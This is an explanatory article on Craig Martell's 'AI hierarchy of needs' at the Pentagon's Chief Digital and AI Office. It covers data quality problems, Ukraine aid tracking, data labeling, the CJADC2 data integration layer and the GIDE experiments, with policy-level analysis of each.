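# Craig Martell's "AI hierarchy of needs": the case for data quality before AI in defense

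## The Pentagon's scattered data and the office created to fix it, 2018 to 2022

Craig Martell is an American computer scientist who served as the first Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, an abbreviation also used for his office) of the US Department of Defense (DoD), from June 2022 to spring 2024. Martell argued that the military had to put its data in order before it could expect much from artificial intelligence. He called this order an "AI hierarchy of needs", with quality data at the bottom, analytics and metrics above it, and AI at the top. When he arrived, the department had already published separate strategies for AI and data, but its staff still struggled to answer fairly basic questions about its money and equipment.

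### Why military data are hard to use

The Defense Department runs on many separate computer systems. The Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force each recruit, train and equip their own people, and each buys software for its own purposes. In a conflict, forces are directed by the combatant commands, headquarters that control units from all the services in one region or for one function. The department's chief information officer, John Sherman, said at a June 2022 symposium, as reported by the U.S. Air Force, that European Command might concentrate on Russia, Indo-Pacific Command on China, and Southern Command on transnational criminal organizations. A commander who wants to know what fuel, missiles and aircraft are available across a region therefore has to piece that together from systems that several services designed for other uses.

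In its Data Strategy (2020), the Department of Defense admitted that it had lacked the management needed to get trusted data to commanders in a usable form. When two systems could not exchange data, people had to do it by hand, which added delay and error. Many of the older systems were not worth the cost of fixing. Access was also limited because staff had long worked on the principle of "need to know", under which whoever holds information withholds it by default. The department wanted to replace this with a "responsibility to provide". In 2020 it was still defining who would set the rules for a data set, who would enforce them, and who would look after the data's quality from day to day so that errors did not go uncorrected, as they can for years when nobody has that job.

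The money that Congress voted for Ukraine in 2022 is a good example. The department received $6.5 billion on March 15. The next day, its comptroller's office ordered that Advana, the department's central data and analytics platform, be the only official source of figures on how the money was used. Each transaction also needed a code marking it as emergency funding, to distinguish it from ordinary spending. The DoD Inspector General, in *The DoD's Use of Ukraine Supplemental Appropriations Act, 2022 Funds* (2022), found that nine accounting systems supplied data to Advana, but only one could track and report this code.

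The comptroller's staff wrote separate translation rules for each system that lacked the code, to assign it inside Advana. The Army Corps of Engineers' system had no direct connection to Advana, so its staff filled in a template for someone else to upload. In March the translation rules missed some Navy transactions, and Advana stopped matching the central budget system until staff found and corrected the fault. Some organizations also shifted costs from ordinary funds to Ukraine funds with summary journal vouchers, single entries that stand for many transactions. An auditor cannot see what the money paid for unless the voucher can be traced to those transactions. The Inspector General made no recommendation, because the comptroller had added its own checks, but declined to vouch for the accuracy of Advana's figures. Congress provided another $20.1 billion in May, and the DoD Inspector General's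 *The DoD's Use of Additional Ukraine Supplemental Appropriations Act, 2022 Funds* (2022) describes the same problems with the same outdated systems.

Press accounts tended to confuse tracking money with tracking weapons. Defense One's *Ukraine Aid Oversight Hindered by Pentagon Record-Keeping, Watchdog Says* (2022) described the July findings as a problem in tracking "money and aid". In December, Nextgov's *DOD's new data king is skeptical of AI 'pixie dust'*, an interview with Martell, said the Inspector General had faulted the department for not using Advana to track weapons shipments. It added that using the platform places an extra burden on soldiers trying to get arms to the Ukrainians as fast as possible. The concern about the burden is reasonable, but the July advisory dealt with funds, and the department was using Advana to report them.

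*The DoD's Accountability of Equipment Provided to Ukraine*, a DoD Inspector General report from October 2022, examined the tracking of the weapons themselves. Under American rules, embassy staff are supposed to check donated arms in person. They must inspect significant equipment at least quarterly, count every sensitive item, including Javelin missiles and night-vision devices, by serial number once a year, and log the results in a separate portal. The US embassy in Kyiv closed from February to May 2022, and even after it reopened, there were too few American staff in the country, with too little freedom of movement, to carry out the checks as the rules required. European Command relied instead on hand receipts from Ukrainian units, updates from the Ukrainian government, automated tracking and intelligence reports. Intelligence could help account for a helicopter or a missile, but it was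 much less useful for night-vision goggles.

The accounting problem fits Martell's view closely. Advana was a modern platform, but its data were only as good as the nine systems that supplied them, and adding AI would not have filled in a code that eight of those systems could not record. The weapons case fits less well. Those data were missing because collecting them meant sending people into a war zone, and better data management in Washington would not change that. Someone has to decide how much time a soldier should spend recording a serial number. Martell told Nextgov that the department needed to work out such questions before the "next Ukraine".

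### An AI strategy, then a data strategy

The Department of Defense turned to AI first. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, approved a classified AI strategy in June 2018, and an unclassified summary followed in February 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). In the summary, the department planned to pick pressing problems, quickly build AI prototypes for them, and spread whatever worked. One example was predictive maintenance, which uses software to forecast when parts of an F-16 fighter or a Bradley armored vehicle will need repair.

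A new body, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was to lead this work and build a "common foundation" of shared data, reusable tools, standards and cloud services. So the planners of 2018 knew that AI needs data. But they scheduled the data work alongside the prototypes, not before them as Martell would later insist, and they told the center to emphasize near-term results.

The Data Strategy came out in October 2020 under a different deputy secretary, David Norquist, who told leaders to "treat data as a weapon system". Its seven goals, abbreviated VAULTIS, are to make data visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. These words overlap in ordinary English, so a hypothetical case may help. Suppose a planner wants to know how many working generators the services have on Pacific bases.

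- Visible: a catalog lists the generator records, where they are and who is responsible for them, so the planner can discover that they exist.
- Accessible: the planner can actually get the records, ideally through a documented software interface and not by emailing a stranger for a spreadsheet.
- Understandable: the records come with definitions, so that the planner knows whether "available" means working or merely delivered.
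- Linked: each generator has one identifier everywhere, which lets the planner join its location to its repair history.
- Trustworthy: the planner can see where the data came from, and somebody checks their quality.
- Interoperable: Army and Navy systems exchange the records in agreed formats without losing the meaning.
- Secure: only authorized people and programs can open the records, and an audit trail covers what they do with them.

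Most of these goals concern finding, combining and protecting data. Accuracy falls mainly under "trustworthy". The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), which replaced both earlier strategies during Martell's tenure, kept VAULTIS and set out separate criteria for data quality, such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF Data Strategy* (2026) still uses VAULTIS as a guide.

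In the 2020 strategy, the Department of Defense also predicted that labeled AI training data and the resulting models would increasingly become its most valuable digital assets. Nextgov noted in *DOD Unveils First Enterprisewide Data Strategy* (2020) that the strategy gave few details about how the department would carry it out. Each service and agency was to write its own implementation plan, which left much of the work to the organizations that had built the incompatible systems.

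One of the strategy's first areas of focus was military operations that involve more than one service, including work on Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). JADC2 was meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, whichever service they belonged to. If an Air Force aircraft detects a ship, an Army missile unit within range should be able to receive the location in time to act on it. That is mostly a data problem, because the two services have to describe the ship, its position and the time of the sighting in ways that both systems can read. The department later added "Combined" to the name to include allies, making it CJADC2, and Martell's office would test the concept in the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE).

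### Four offices become one

By 2021, responsibility for data and AI was split among four offices. The Chief Data Officer governed data policy, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center developed AI. The Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists, took on urgent software problems, and the Office of Advancing Analytics ran Advana under the comptroller. On December 8, 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered that a single senior official, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, be placed above the first three, effective February 1, 2022. When the new office opened, she added the Advana office through the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). Sherman, who ran the new office until a permanent chief arrived, said that joining the offices would give the department "end-to-end" cohesion,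 from collecting and curating data to advanced analytics, according to The Watch's *U.S. Defense Department moves closer to digital cohesion*.

Hicks's memorandum gave the CDAO three main jobs: to lead strategy and policy on data, analytics and AI; to break down barriers to their adoption inside the department; and to provide digital infrastructure and services that the military branches and defense agencies could build on. The office would also spread proven tools and send technical help in a crisis. Its chief reported directly to the deputy secretary and had legal authority to access all the department's data. The office took over the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's power to sign contracts and could use special hiring rules.

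The Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), issued the same day, limited the new office's authority. The chief information officer kept cloud computing, networks and cybersecurity, and the under secretary for research kept policy on AI from basic research through early prototypes. Advana moved to the CDAO, but the comptroller continued to oversee financial IT systems, including the accounting systems that supplied Advana. The Chief Data Officer's supporting staff also moved to the CDAO, but a 2019 law required the Chief Data Officer to keep reporting through the chief information officer, and Hicks asked the new office to draft legislation to change that.

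So Martell would inherit an office with the right to see nearly everything but little power to make anyone else rebuild a system. The department said the CDAO reached full operating capability on June 1, 2022, which probably overstated its readiness. In December, Martell told Nextgov that he and his colleagues had spent the previous six months working out how to merge the four organizations into one.

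### Martell's work before the Pentagon

Martell had a doctorate in computer science from the University of Pennsylvania, and in 2003 he joined the faculty of the Naval Postgraduate School, a graduate university in Monterey, California, for military officers. His field was natural-language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Much of the work in that field depends on labeled data, as does much military AI.

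A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. In labeled data, each example comes with the right answer, such as whether a photograph contains a tank. During training, software adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The developers then test the model on labeled examples that they kept out of the training and count how many it gets right. Even a military that buys a finished model from a company needs labeled examples of its own to find out how far it should trust the model.

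Martell had run into a lack of labeled data before. Forsyth and Martell (2007) observed in *Lexical and Discourse Analysis of Online Chat Dialog* that researchers had done little work on online chat, in part because no annotated collections were available to them. Martell and his colleagues made one. His 2008 announcement, *Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) Chat Corpus*, reported that they had gathered about 500,000 chat posts and that the first release contained 10,567, roughly 2%. Preparing the posts was harder than gathering them. The team masked private information by hand, tagged each word with its part of speech, and labeled each post with its role in the conversation, such as a greeting or a question. The posts dated from October and November 2006, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *NPS Internet Chatroom Conversations, Release 1.0* (2010). The consortium's *New from LDC*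 suggested that researchers could use the collection to develop programs that detect the topic of a conversation or profile an author.

He then moved into industry, leading AI teams at LinkedIn and later heading machine learning at Dropbox and Lyft, according to GovCIO Media's *Industry Expert Craig Martell Tapped as New Pentagon AI Chief*. These companies' products generate data as people use them, an advantage the military often lacks. A Lyft ride leaves a record of the pickup, route and fare without anyone filling in a form, but when a soldier hands over a crate of missiles, there may be no digital record unless somebody makes one.

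Hicks announced the appointment in April 2022 and said she hoped it would speed up the department's development and fielding of AI. Martell started on June 6. Two days later, on stage with Sherman at the symposium that the U.S. Air Force covered, he said the idea that the Pentagon should behave more like a technology company was partly true, but much about the department could not work that way. But he saw no sense in the government building its own solution where industry already had one.

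## Martell's argument that data comes before AI, 2022 to 2024

Six months into the job, Martell had decided that his office should leave building most AI models to industry. He told an intelligence-systems conference in San Antonio on December 13, 2022, that the CDAO had first expected to make modeling tools for government staff. "We no longer think that's the case," he said, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's AI ambitions require high-quality data, CDAO's Martell says* (2022). Officials who needed a model would usually go to a contractor. The CDAO would supply the "scaffolding" around the model, such as labeled data for building it and a way to monitor it once troops were using it.

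### Dashboards before AI

In his December 2022 interview with Nextgov, Martell complained that too many managers felt they did not know what their data meant and so wanted "magical pixie dust called AI". Breaking Defense's *No 'magical pixie dust'* (2022) reported that he used the phrase again in San Antonio. He said that people who asked for AI had a hard problem and hoped a machine would solve it, and that he could not deliver pixie dust but could deliver high-quality data.

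Martell thought most of these people actually wanted "a really good dashboard that just tells them where their stuff is". A dashboard is a screen that shows current figures from one or more databases. In May 2023, MeriTalk reported, he said clean data and a dashboard would meet the "vast majority" of the demand for AI he had heard. He gave the example of commanders who want to know how many tanks there are, where they are, and whether they are ready. By the time he left in spring 2024, he had put the share at 80%, according to AFCEA's *Clean Data First, Develop AI Later*.

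Martell gave no count of requests to support the 80% figure, so it is best treated as an experienced manager's impression. Even if it is accurate, the other 20% of requests could include most of what the military hopes to gain from AI. A dashboard cannot identify a tank in drone video, for example, and Defense News noted that the department had more than 685 AI projects under way in early 2021, several of them tied to major weapons systems.

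An invented example illustrates Martell's argument. Suppose one database lists 60 tanks and another lists 50, and 10 of the tanks appear in both. Adding the two lists gives 110 tanks, but the correct total is 100 because 10 were counted twice. Staff can find the duplicates only if both databases identify each tank the same way, such as by serial number. Once they have merged the lists, a dashboard can show the commander the total without any AI.

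### Labels and metrics

"No vendor is going to label your data for you," Martell said at the December 13 conference, but vendors were doing that work. He told members of the House Armed Services Committee on March 9, 2023, that the department was giving labeling to industry and should stop, according to the hearing transcript, *Defense in a Digital Era* (2024). He argued that military staff are the experts on what a battlefield image contains, so the government should decide which examples are "A" and which are "B", and should own the result as its intellectual property.

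A government that owns its data labels can give them to a second contractor if the first one fails or raises its price. It can also check a vendor's accuracy figures for itself. Contractors could still do much of the labeling, since the government doesn't have to produce the labels to own them. By 2024 Martell was planning "data labeling as a service", in which the CDAO would provide contracts and expertise to units that did not know how to label data.

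He also thought labeling was the hardest and most often ignored part of building AI. At an event that AFCEA covered, he said anyone with a doctorate in the field knows that labeling and formatting data takes 90% of the time and building the model takes 10%. His experience with the chat corpus fits that description.

Martell explained why the middle layer, analytics and metrics, is needed at his last House hearing on March 22, 2024. "AI is statistics at scale," he said in the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025). A model uses measurements of the past to predict the future, so its users have to know how well it predicts. To find out, they need a measure, such as the share of correct predictions, and a reliable record of what happened.

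The invented tanks show what goes wrong without that record. Suppose a contractor builds a model that predicts whether each of the 100 tanks is ready, and the army tests the model against its own "ready" and "not ready" labels, 20 of which are wrong. A perfect model would disagree with the labels on those 20 tanks and score 80%. A model that reproduced all 20 mistakes would be right about only 80 tanks but score 100%, so the army would buy the worse model. A better algorithm cannot fix this, because someone has to inspect the tanks.

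In the same testimony, Martell also used "metrics" to describe dashboards that officials reviewed at monthly meetings with the deputy secretary to see how well each part of the Pentagon's leadership was meeting its goals. A unit can have an excellent dashboard and still have no way to test a model. Both kinds of metrics require somebody to record outcomes, which the department often failed to do. Choosing good measures was hard for the CDAO too. When the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, asked in March 2023 how Congress should judge the office, Martell said he wanted to measure outcomes rather than effort, but one of his suggestions was to count the dashboards in use.

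Testing also has to continue after delivery. A model trained on peacetime data may fail once the fighting starts, because roads have craters and the enemy behaves differently. Martell said the department tended to "ship and forget" its models. He told the House Armed Services Committee that he wished his office had gotten further on monitoring in his two years, and that monitoring would be his biggest charge to his successor, Radha Plumb.

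### Algorithms, data and China

Martell thought labeling data could decide the competition with China. "If we don't label at scale, we're not going to win," he said at a symposium in Colorado, according to ExecutiveGov (2023). At the March 2023 hearing, Representative Matt Gaetz of Florida suggested the United States first had to catch up. Martell disagreed, saying the country was as far ahead as anyone in technology and talent, but that China was "doubling down" on high-quality data and computing power. He said the United States had the computing power and needed to work on the data.

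The reason he gave Gaetz was that "most algorithms are commoditized and anybody has access to them". If every country can get the same algorithms, the one with better data will have better AI. Gaetz asked about the data that China might collect through the cranes it sells to American ports and the Chinese drones that American police fly. Martell said he was no expert on Chinese collection, but he agreed that data from more places would produce more robust AI.

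This exchange does not distinguish having data from having the right data for a task. Records from port cranes might help China forecast American shipping, but they would not teach a model to recognize an American tank. Martell's own argument was mostly about having the right data. He offered no evidence in open session that China's data were better in that sense, and suggested continuing in the closed session. His claim about algorithms was also too broad. It fits image recognition, where researchers publish most of their methods, better than large language models, which few organizations could afford to train.

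In March 2024 Gaetz asked what would happen if a contractor such as Lockheed Martin claimed to own the data from its weapons. Martell proposed splitting each system into a data layer and an application layer, with a separate market for each. He said the data fundamentally belong to the government, but a contractor that has put work into making them usable should be able to sell access, as long as competitors can buy it too. Gaetz worried that contractors would charge so much that only their own applications could use the data. This is probably the weakest point in the case for government ownership, since a legal right to data is worth little if nobody can afford to exercise it. A few minutes later, Martell told another member that writing suitable contracts was "a really big set of work".

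### Three versions of the hierarchy, and an older one

The first version of the hierarchy that Martell gave Congress, in March 2023, had talent, culture and leadership, which he called "enablers", at the bottom. Quality data was the next layer up and the office's "number-one priority". The analytics and AI layers drew on it.

In its November 2023 strategy, the Department of Defense drew a pyramid with three layers. Quality data formed the base, "insightful analytics and metrics" the middle, and Responsible AI the top. Responsible AI is the department's name for designing and using AI in line with its ethical principles. Talent moved outside the pyramid and became one of the enablers around it. Data governance, the rules on who looks after data and how, supports the lower layers, and assurance, which covers testing and evaluation, supports Responsible AI. In March 2024, Martell listed only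 data, metrics and AI.

Several news reports got the November version wrong. Nextgov's *DOD’s new AI and data strategy aims to scale adoption* described five progressive tiers: data, governance, analytics, assurance and Responsible AI. Defense and Munitions' *DOD releases AI adoption strategy* and GovCon Wire's *Inside The Pentagon’s New AI Strategy* listed the same five. The strategy covers all five in one paragraph, which may explain the mistake. Putting governance in a separate tier above data wrongly implies that the department could get good data first and decide who looks after them later.

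The first version was probably a better guide to what the department had to do, though the three-layer version is easier to remember, because the department needed people with the skill and time to maintain its data and leaders who would reward that work. Martell told the March 2023 hearing that a service member might do a data job for one tour and then move to something completely different, and that officers earned promotion for leadership rather than success with data.

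Monica Rogati, an adviser on data science and AI, published an essay titled *The AI Hierarchy of Needs* on HackerNoon in 2017, before the CDAO existed. Rogati compared AI to self-actualization, which sits at the top of the psychologist Abraham Maslow's pyramid of human needs, above food and shelter. She acknowledged that the software engineer Jay Kreps had already made the same comparison. Martell's office probably took the phrase from Rogati, directly or through its spread in the technology industry, but neither the strategy nor his spoken testimony at the two hearings credits her essay.

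Rogati's pyramid has more steps than Martell's. A company first collects data, then moves and stores them reliably, then explores and cleans them. Martell put all of these steps under quality data. Rogati's later steps are analytics, metrics and labels, then experiments with simple models, and finally the most advanced AI.

Rogati placed labeling alongside analytics because a company at that stage knows what it wants to predict. Martell usually described labeling as part of getting the data right. Rogati also wanted companies to try a simple method before a complex one, and to release a model to some users before releasing it to everyone. The department's assurance process covers testing, but no layer of its pyramid requires checking whether a simple rule would work as well as a model.

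### What counts as quality data

At a conference in May 2023, Martell defined quality data as data that is correct, has an owner, is easy to access, and is updated often enough, according to AFCEA's *Quality Data and Validation Are Critical for AI*. In an appendix to the November strategy, the department listed seven dimensions of quality to use alongside the VAULTIS goals from 2020. The invented tank records can illustrate each dimension.

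| Dimension | What the data's owner checks | A failure in the tank records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether values match reality | 20 of the 100 readiness labels are wrong |
| Completeness | Whether the expected information is there | Some tanks have no location |
| Conformity | Whether the data follow agreed standards | One database uses its own date format |
| Consistency | Whether a value is the same everywhere | A tank is "ready" in one list and "in repair" in the other |
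| Uniqueness | Whether each thing or event has one record | 10 tanks appear twice |
| Integrity | Whether the data's origin and history are known | Nobody can tell who changed a tank's status |
| Timeliness | How soon after an event the data are available | A breakdown on Monday appears on Friday |

The department wanted the people who produce data to maintain them, without one central team in charge. It called this treating "data as a product". In May 2023 Martell contrasted a product with an asset, which people tend to guard. A product has customers, and he argued that data have value only to the degree that those customers succeed. This was at least a change of language, since Nextgov's account of his December interview had described data officers who would treat data as an asset.

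The people who produce data do the work, but others get most of the benefit. A maintenance crew that already knows which of its tanks run gains little from entering their status every day for a planner in another country. Companies solve this problem by charging their customers, but a crew cannot charge the planner. Martell said in March 2023 that the work had to be "aligned with incentives", but the department's strategy described the duties of data owners in much more detail than their rewards.

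### Building every layer at once

In March 2023, Martell told the House Armed Services Committee that his office would work on all the layers of the hierarchy "simultaneously". At a press briefing that November, MeriTalk (2023) reported, he explained that the hierarchy was logical and not temporal, meaning that AI depended on good data but work on AI could start before the data was finished. He said that without high-quality data, both analytics and AI were "a fool's errand".

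If the department can build all the layers at once, their order rules out less than it first seems to. It still rules out trusting a model for a task when nobody has checked the data for that task, and buying a model without labels and metrics to judge it by. It also affects spending, since Martell said in May 2023 that most of his office's effort would go to quality data, metrics and dashboards. But one command could build a good AI system while the rest of the department's records remained messy. This version of the claim is easy to defend, partly because few AI developers would disagree with it.

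Martell sometimes encouraged the stricter reading of the hierarchy, as when he said in March 2024 that quality data "has to precede AI". CDAO's own guidance, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, expands on the hierarchy but is less strict. It recommends a sequence and encourages organizations to change the order to suit their missions.

In March 2023, Representative Morgan Luttrell of Texas asked Martell how the department would clean its data in time to get information back to troops in combat. Martell replied that the department would "have to act on dirty data" until it got the data right. His rule was "no new bad", meaning that new systems would have to handle data properly from the start. The department would fix old systems as their contracts came up for renewal. Luttrell said this seemed slow, and Martell agreed.

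Acting on dirty data is consistent with calling AI a fool's errand without good data, provided people know how bad the data are. Suppose inspectors check a sample of the invented tanks and find that one label in five is wrong. A model then scores 68% against the labels. If its mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, its true accuracy is (0.68 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20), or 80%. The army has learned how good the model is without correcting every record. But if the model was trained on the same bad labels, its mistakes may well match theirs, and the calculation will be wrong.

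"No new bad" is harder to follow than it sounds, because every rushed fix risks becoming another old system that cannot exchange data with the others. Breaking Defense's *‘Fight tonight’ vs ‘Getting it right’* described Martell's view that the military could quickly build custom solutions to urgent problems but needed a more systematic approach to make them last.

Data quality depends on how the data will be used. In the strategy's appendix, the department called user needs and local requirements "the basis of data quality" and described the seven dimensions as "relative". Week-old tank records may be fine for planning next year's budget but useless to a commander who is about to attack. Even "ready" is ambiguous, because a tank that can drive in a parade may not be able to fire. The people labeling the records need to know which meaning the user intends.

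Some data repairs make sense before anyone knows how the data will be used. Almost every user will want one record per tank, a known source and a named owner. Other repairs, including most labeling, have to wait until the use is known. The strategy gave data owners limited help in choosing what to prepare for, because Martell did not want to pick "a handful of AI-enabled warfighting capabilities" when technology could change within a week, as he told reporters in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon redefines its overarching plan to accelerate data and AI adoption* (2023). *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists six inputs that an AI project needs, with the mission first and data second.

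Waiting for a use before saving data also risks permanently losing records that later turn out to be useful. In March 2024, Representative Seth Moulton of Massachusetts complained that the military was throwing away data from many F-35 missions because it had nowhere to store them. Martell called such data "exhaust" and could not say when the losses would stop.

Rogati's essay advised companies to start small and warned them not to spend a year building infrastructure unconnected to any product. At Jawbone, which made fitness trackers, Rogati's team took sleep data through every layer of the pyramid, then did the same for steps and later for food. Martell had come to a similar view by March 2024, when he told Luttrell that the department could not decide in advance which data should move between organizations, and would have to watch the data flow and deal with policy questions as they came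 up.

In December 2022 Martell told Nextgov that change would have to come from the bottom up, without much top-down demand. By May 2023 he had chosen two uses of data to push from the top: measures of how well the department ran its own business, and JADC2. He expected commanders' needs in JADC2 to show which data mattered, and planned to use the program "as a marketing project to actually force quality data".

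## The data integration layer and the command experiments, 2023 to 2024

Martell could test his argument on military operations through Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). In a 2023 SecurityWeek interview, *Insider Q&A*, he described JADC2's goal as getting "the right data to the right place at the right time".

But part of the plan was older than Martell's argument. The Pentagon set JADC2's goals in 2019. Before Martell arrived in June 2022, its planners had listed publishing data in a catalog with common interfaces as one of the tasks, according to *Battle Management* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. A catalog and interfaces became the two main parts of the data integration layer his office built. So his argument probably explains the priority the office gave this work better than it explains the design.

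### How the data integration layer works

At the March 2023 hearing, Mike Gallagher complained that JADC2 was breaking up into separate plans for each service. Martell told the House Armed Services Committee that he had no objection to the services building systems for their own needs. His office would leave those systems in place and extract their data so that commanders could use all of it together.

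Without a data integration layer, military operations centers rely heavily on what officials call the "swivel chair". GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) describes analysts looking from one screen to another and typing what they find into yet another system.

Martell said in March 2024 that the layer consists of a catalog and a set of application programming interfaces (APIs). Developers use the catalog to find out what data exist and what the data mean. An API is an agreed way for one program to request data from another. Applications from competing companies run on top of the layer. Martell compared the data to a word-processing document that either Google's or Microsoft's software can open. Two commanders could choose applications from different vendors without anyone having to rebuild the underlying data.

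GAO's 2023 audit gives the example of an aircraft that detects a threat and sends the data to the commander of a carrier strike group, who orders ships to attack it. With some invented details, the data integration layer might handle that as follows:

1. An Air Force plane detects a ship. The Air Force's own system records the ship's position and the time.
2. An API on that system makes the record available to authorized programs.
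3. Developers have already used the catalog to learn what each field in the record means, and have connected the strike group's application to the API.
4. The application requests the record and shows the ship on a map, next to the Navy's own ships.
5. The commander decides whether to attack and sends an order to one of those ships.

The layer makes this faster, but it does not correct the data. Suppose the Air Force system records local time in Japan, and the Navy application reads it as Greenwich time, which is nine hours behind. A nine-hour-old sighting will then look new. A ship moving at 20 knots covers 180 nautical miles in that time, so the commander gets a badly wrong location, though sooner than if an analyst had typed it in. An accurate catalog entry would prevent this, but someone has to write it and keep it up to date.

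A shared layer can also save a lot of engineering. Linking ten systems directly to one another takes 45 connections, but linking each one to the layer takes only ten. The saving depends on common standards, and GAO reported in 2025 that the department's APIs often lacked them. Contractors also owned some of the APIs, which can limit the government's freedom to connect or update software. CDAO officials told GAO that their work with vendors on this problem had been successful.

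### The experiments of 2023

The North American Aerospace Defense Command, which the United States runs with Canada, and US Northern Command held the first four Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). In September 2022, DefenseScoop reported, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks told Martell's office, the CDAO, to relaunch the series. The experiments became the office's main way of testing the data layer.

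The relaunched GIDE events ran about every three months and used live data on the military's working networks. Martell told the House Armed Services Committee that data owners and company engineers sat in the same room as the military staff. When the staff needed something new, the data owners looked for the data, the engineers changed the software, and the new version was ready within days. This part of GIDE probably fits his argument best, because a commander's actual need determined which data people worked on.

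GIDE V ran from January 30 to February 2, 2023, with participants at the Pentagon, several combatant commands and other posts around the world. The office's announcement, *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments* (Dietlin, 2023), called it the department's first joint, global experiment of this scale to use data, analytics and AI. The experiment was meant to inform later work on data integration. In March, Martell told Congress that the series would identify gaps in what the commands could do. One question was whether lessons from European Command would hold in the Pacific, where much of the fighting would be at sea.

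At the same hearing, Representative Pat Ryan of New York asked how quickly the CDAO could build the layer. In a written answer, Martell promised version 1.0, a prototype in the classified cloud, by the end of May for use in GIDE 6, with a new version every quarter. GIDE 6 ran from June 5 to July 26, according to CDAO's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Sixth Global Information Dominance* (2023), and again drew people from every service and several commands. The office planned to assess the layer's performance and measure how much it helped the participants. Martell gave no figures for either in his written testimony the following March.

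Pressure for a quick result grew in 2023. DefenseScoop's *DOD might not be on track to enable joint integration* describes an amendment from Ryan that the House Armed Services Committee adopted that June. Members doubted that the services' own projects would connect the force quickly enough. They backed the CDAO as the lead office for the data layer and asked it for a progress report by March 1, 2024. In the summer of 2023, Hicks ordered the office to deliver a "minimum viable capability", a first version good enough to use, by the end of the year.

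GIDE 7 followed, and ExecutiveGov summed up the year's first three events as war games about global crises and evaluations of policies and tactics. GIDE 8, from December 4 to 15, brought together all the services and combatant commands, the Joint Staff (which supports the country's top military officers) and international partners. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Last Global Information Dominance*, its subjects were "global integration", roughly the work of giving commands in different regions a shared picture so that they can plan together, and "joint fires", in which one service's weapons attack targets that another may have found.

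### What the department declared

The department declared success at GIDE 8, and Hicks announced it publicly in February 2024. *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability* (Clark, 2024) describes the capability as a combination of software applications, data integration and new operating concepts. JADC2 was renamed CJADC2 in 2023. DefenseScoop reported that Hicks called the capability "real and ready now", fast and extremely reliable, but would not say where it was or what it was for.

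In *Statement for the Record*, Martell (2024) wrote that the capability let the Joint Staff and combatant commands perform global integration and was "available to the warfighter today". He did not say that the department had reached the same point in joint fires, GIDE 8's other subject. His deputy, Margaret Palmieri, said in DefenseScoop's *Experiments enabled a CJADC2 minimum viable capability* that legislative and other hurdles still kept the tool from widespread use. The two accounts are compatible if a few commands had the capability and most did not.

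The people who judged the capability had also set the deadline and built the software. The department published no error rate, number of users or comparison with the old method. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy would want to know which commands can share which data, but the department could have published, for example, how long a task took with the old and new methods without naming the command.

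The best public evidence of results came from GAO in 2025. Central Command told the auditors that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting data-sharing and processing tools from a GIDE event. The CDAO also connected two large systems so planners could see immediately whether they had the supplies for a proposed operation. Planners had previously gathered that information separately and combined it in documents and slides.

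The logistics example is close to what Martell had promised, a better view of where things are. The tenfold figure is harder to interpret, because GAO did not report the starting number or how many of the targets were correct. The number of mistakes could also have grown tenfold, and by Martell's reasoning the command would need a reliable record of outcomes to find out.

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps made similar gains with its own series of experiments, Scarlet Dragon, which ran on a three-month cycle similar to GIDE's. Corps officials told GAO that they had made 62 software updates in ten months of a deployment. During another operation, the corps's targeting team processed 55 targets a day, and officials thought advanced AI might raise that to 5,000.

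### More money for applications than for data

In fiscal 2023 the CDAO received $36.8 million to bring AI to the combatant commands. It spent the money on a limited rollout of Maven Smart System, which combines sensor and intelligence data for commanders and uses AI to help find targets. Martell told Congress that this would not meet demand. For fiscal 2024 the office requested $225.5 million for its JADC2 team, provisionally divided into $127.5 million for applications such as Maven, $54 million for the data integration layer and $44 million for GIDE.

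Applications made up 57% of the request and the data layer 24%, even though the office's first priority was data. This is partly because Martell gave these figures in reply to Gallagher, who had asked how he would extend Maven's capabilities to more commands. Licenses for finished commercial software may also cost more than the interfaces beneath it. The office also worked on data through Advana, and the applications money was partly meant to secure the government's rights to its data.

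Martell's best defense is probably what he called a "virtuous cycle," in which useful software makes commanders want more, and that creates demand for better data. This is a good reason to buy applications early. But it is hard to reconcile with his stricter statements that quality data must come before AI, since commands were getting AI software while the shared data layer was still a prototype.

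His office also had only a limited say over total spending on command-and-control work under CJADC2. The department requested over $1.4 billion for this work in fiscal 2025, according to GAO, and the services and commands were running many of the projects.

### Dashboards and AI tools

Martell's office made more measurable progress on the middle layer of his hierarchy, analytics and metrics. By March 2024 Advana had more than 100,000 users, and Martell expected over 150,000 during that fiscal year. The CDAO used Advana to run Pulse, a set of dashboards that showed Hicks and the defense secretary how the department was doing on its priorities.

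In July 2023 Hicks ordered the responsible offices to update their priority metrics before the fiscal year ended and to plan how to connect the metrics to authoritative sources. By the end of September, 105 of the 119 metrics, or 88%, used data to calculate a current value. The CDAO sent engineers to offices that needed help. At Washington Headquarters Services, which runs support services for the Pentagon, the engineers found sources and built prototype dashboards for 30 of 34 metrics. The Air Force later added 60 metrics of its own with little help.

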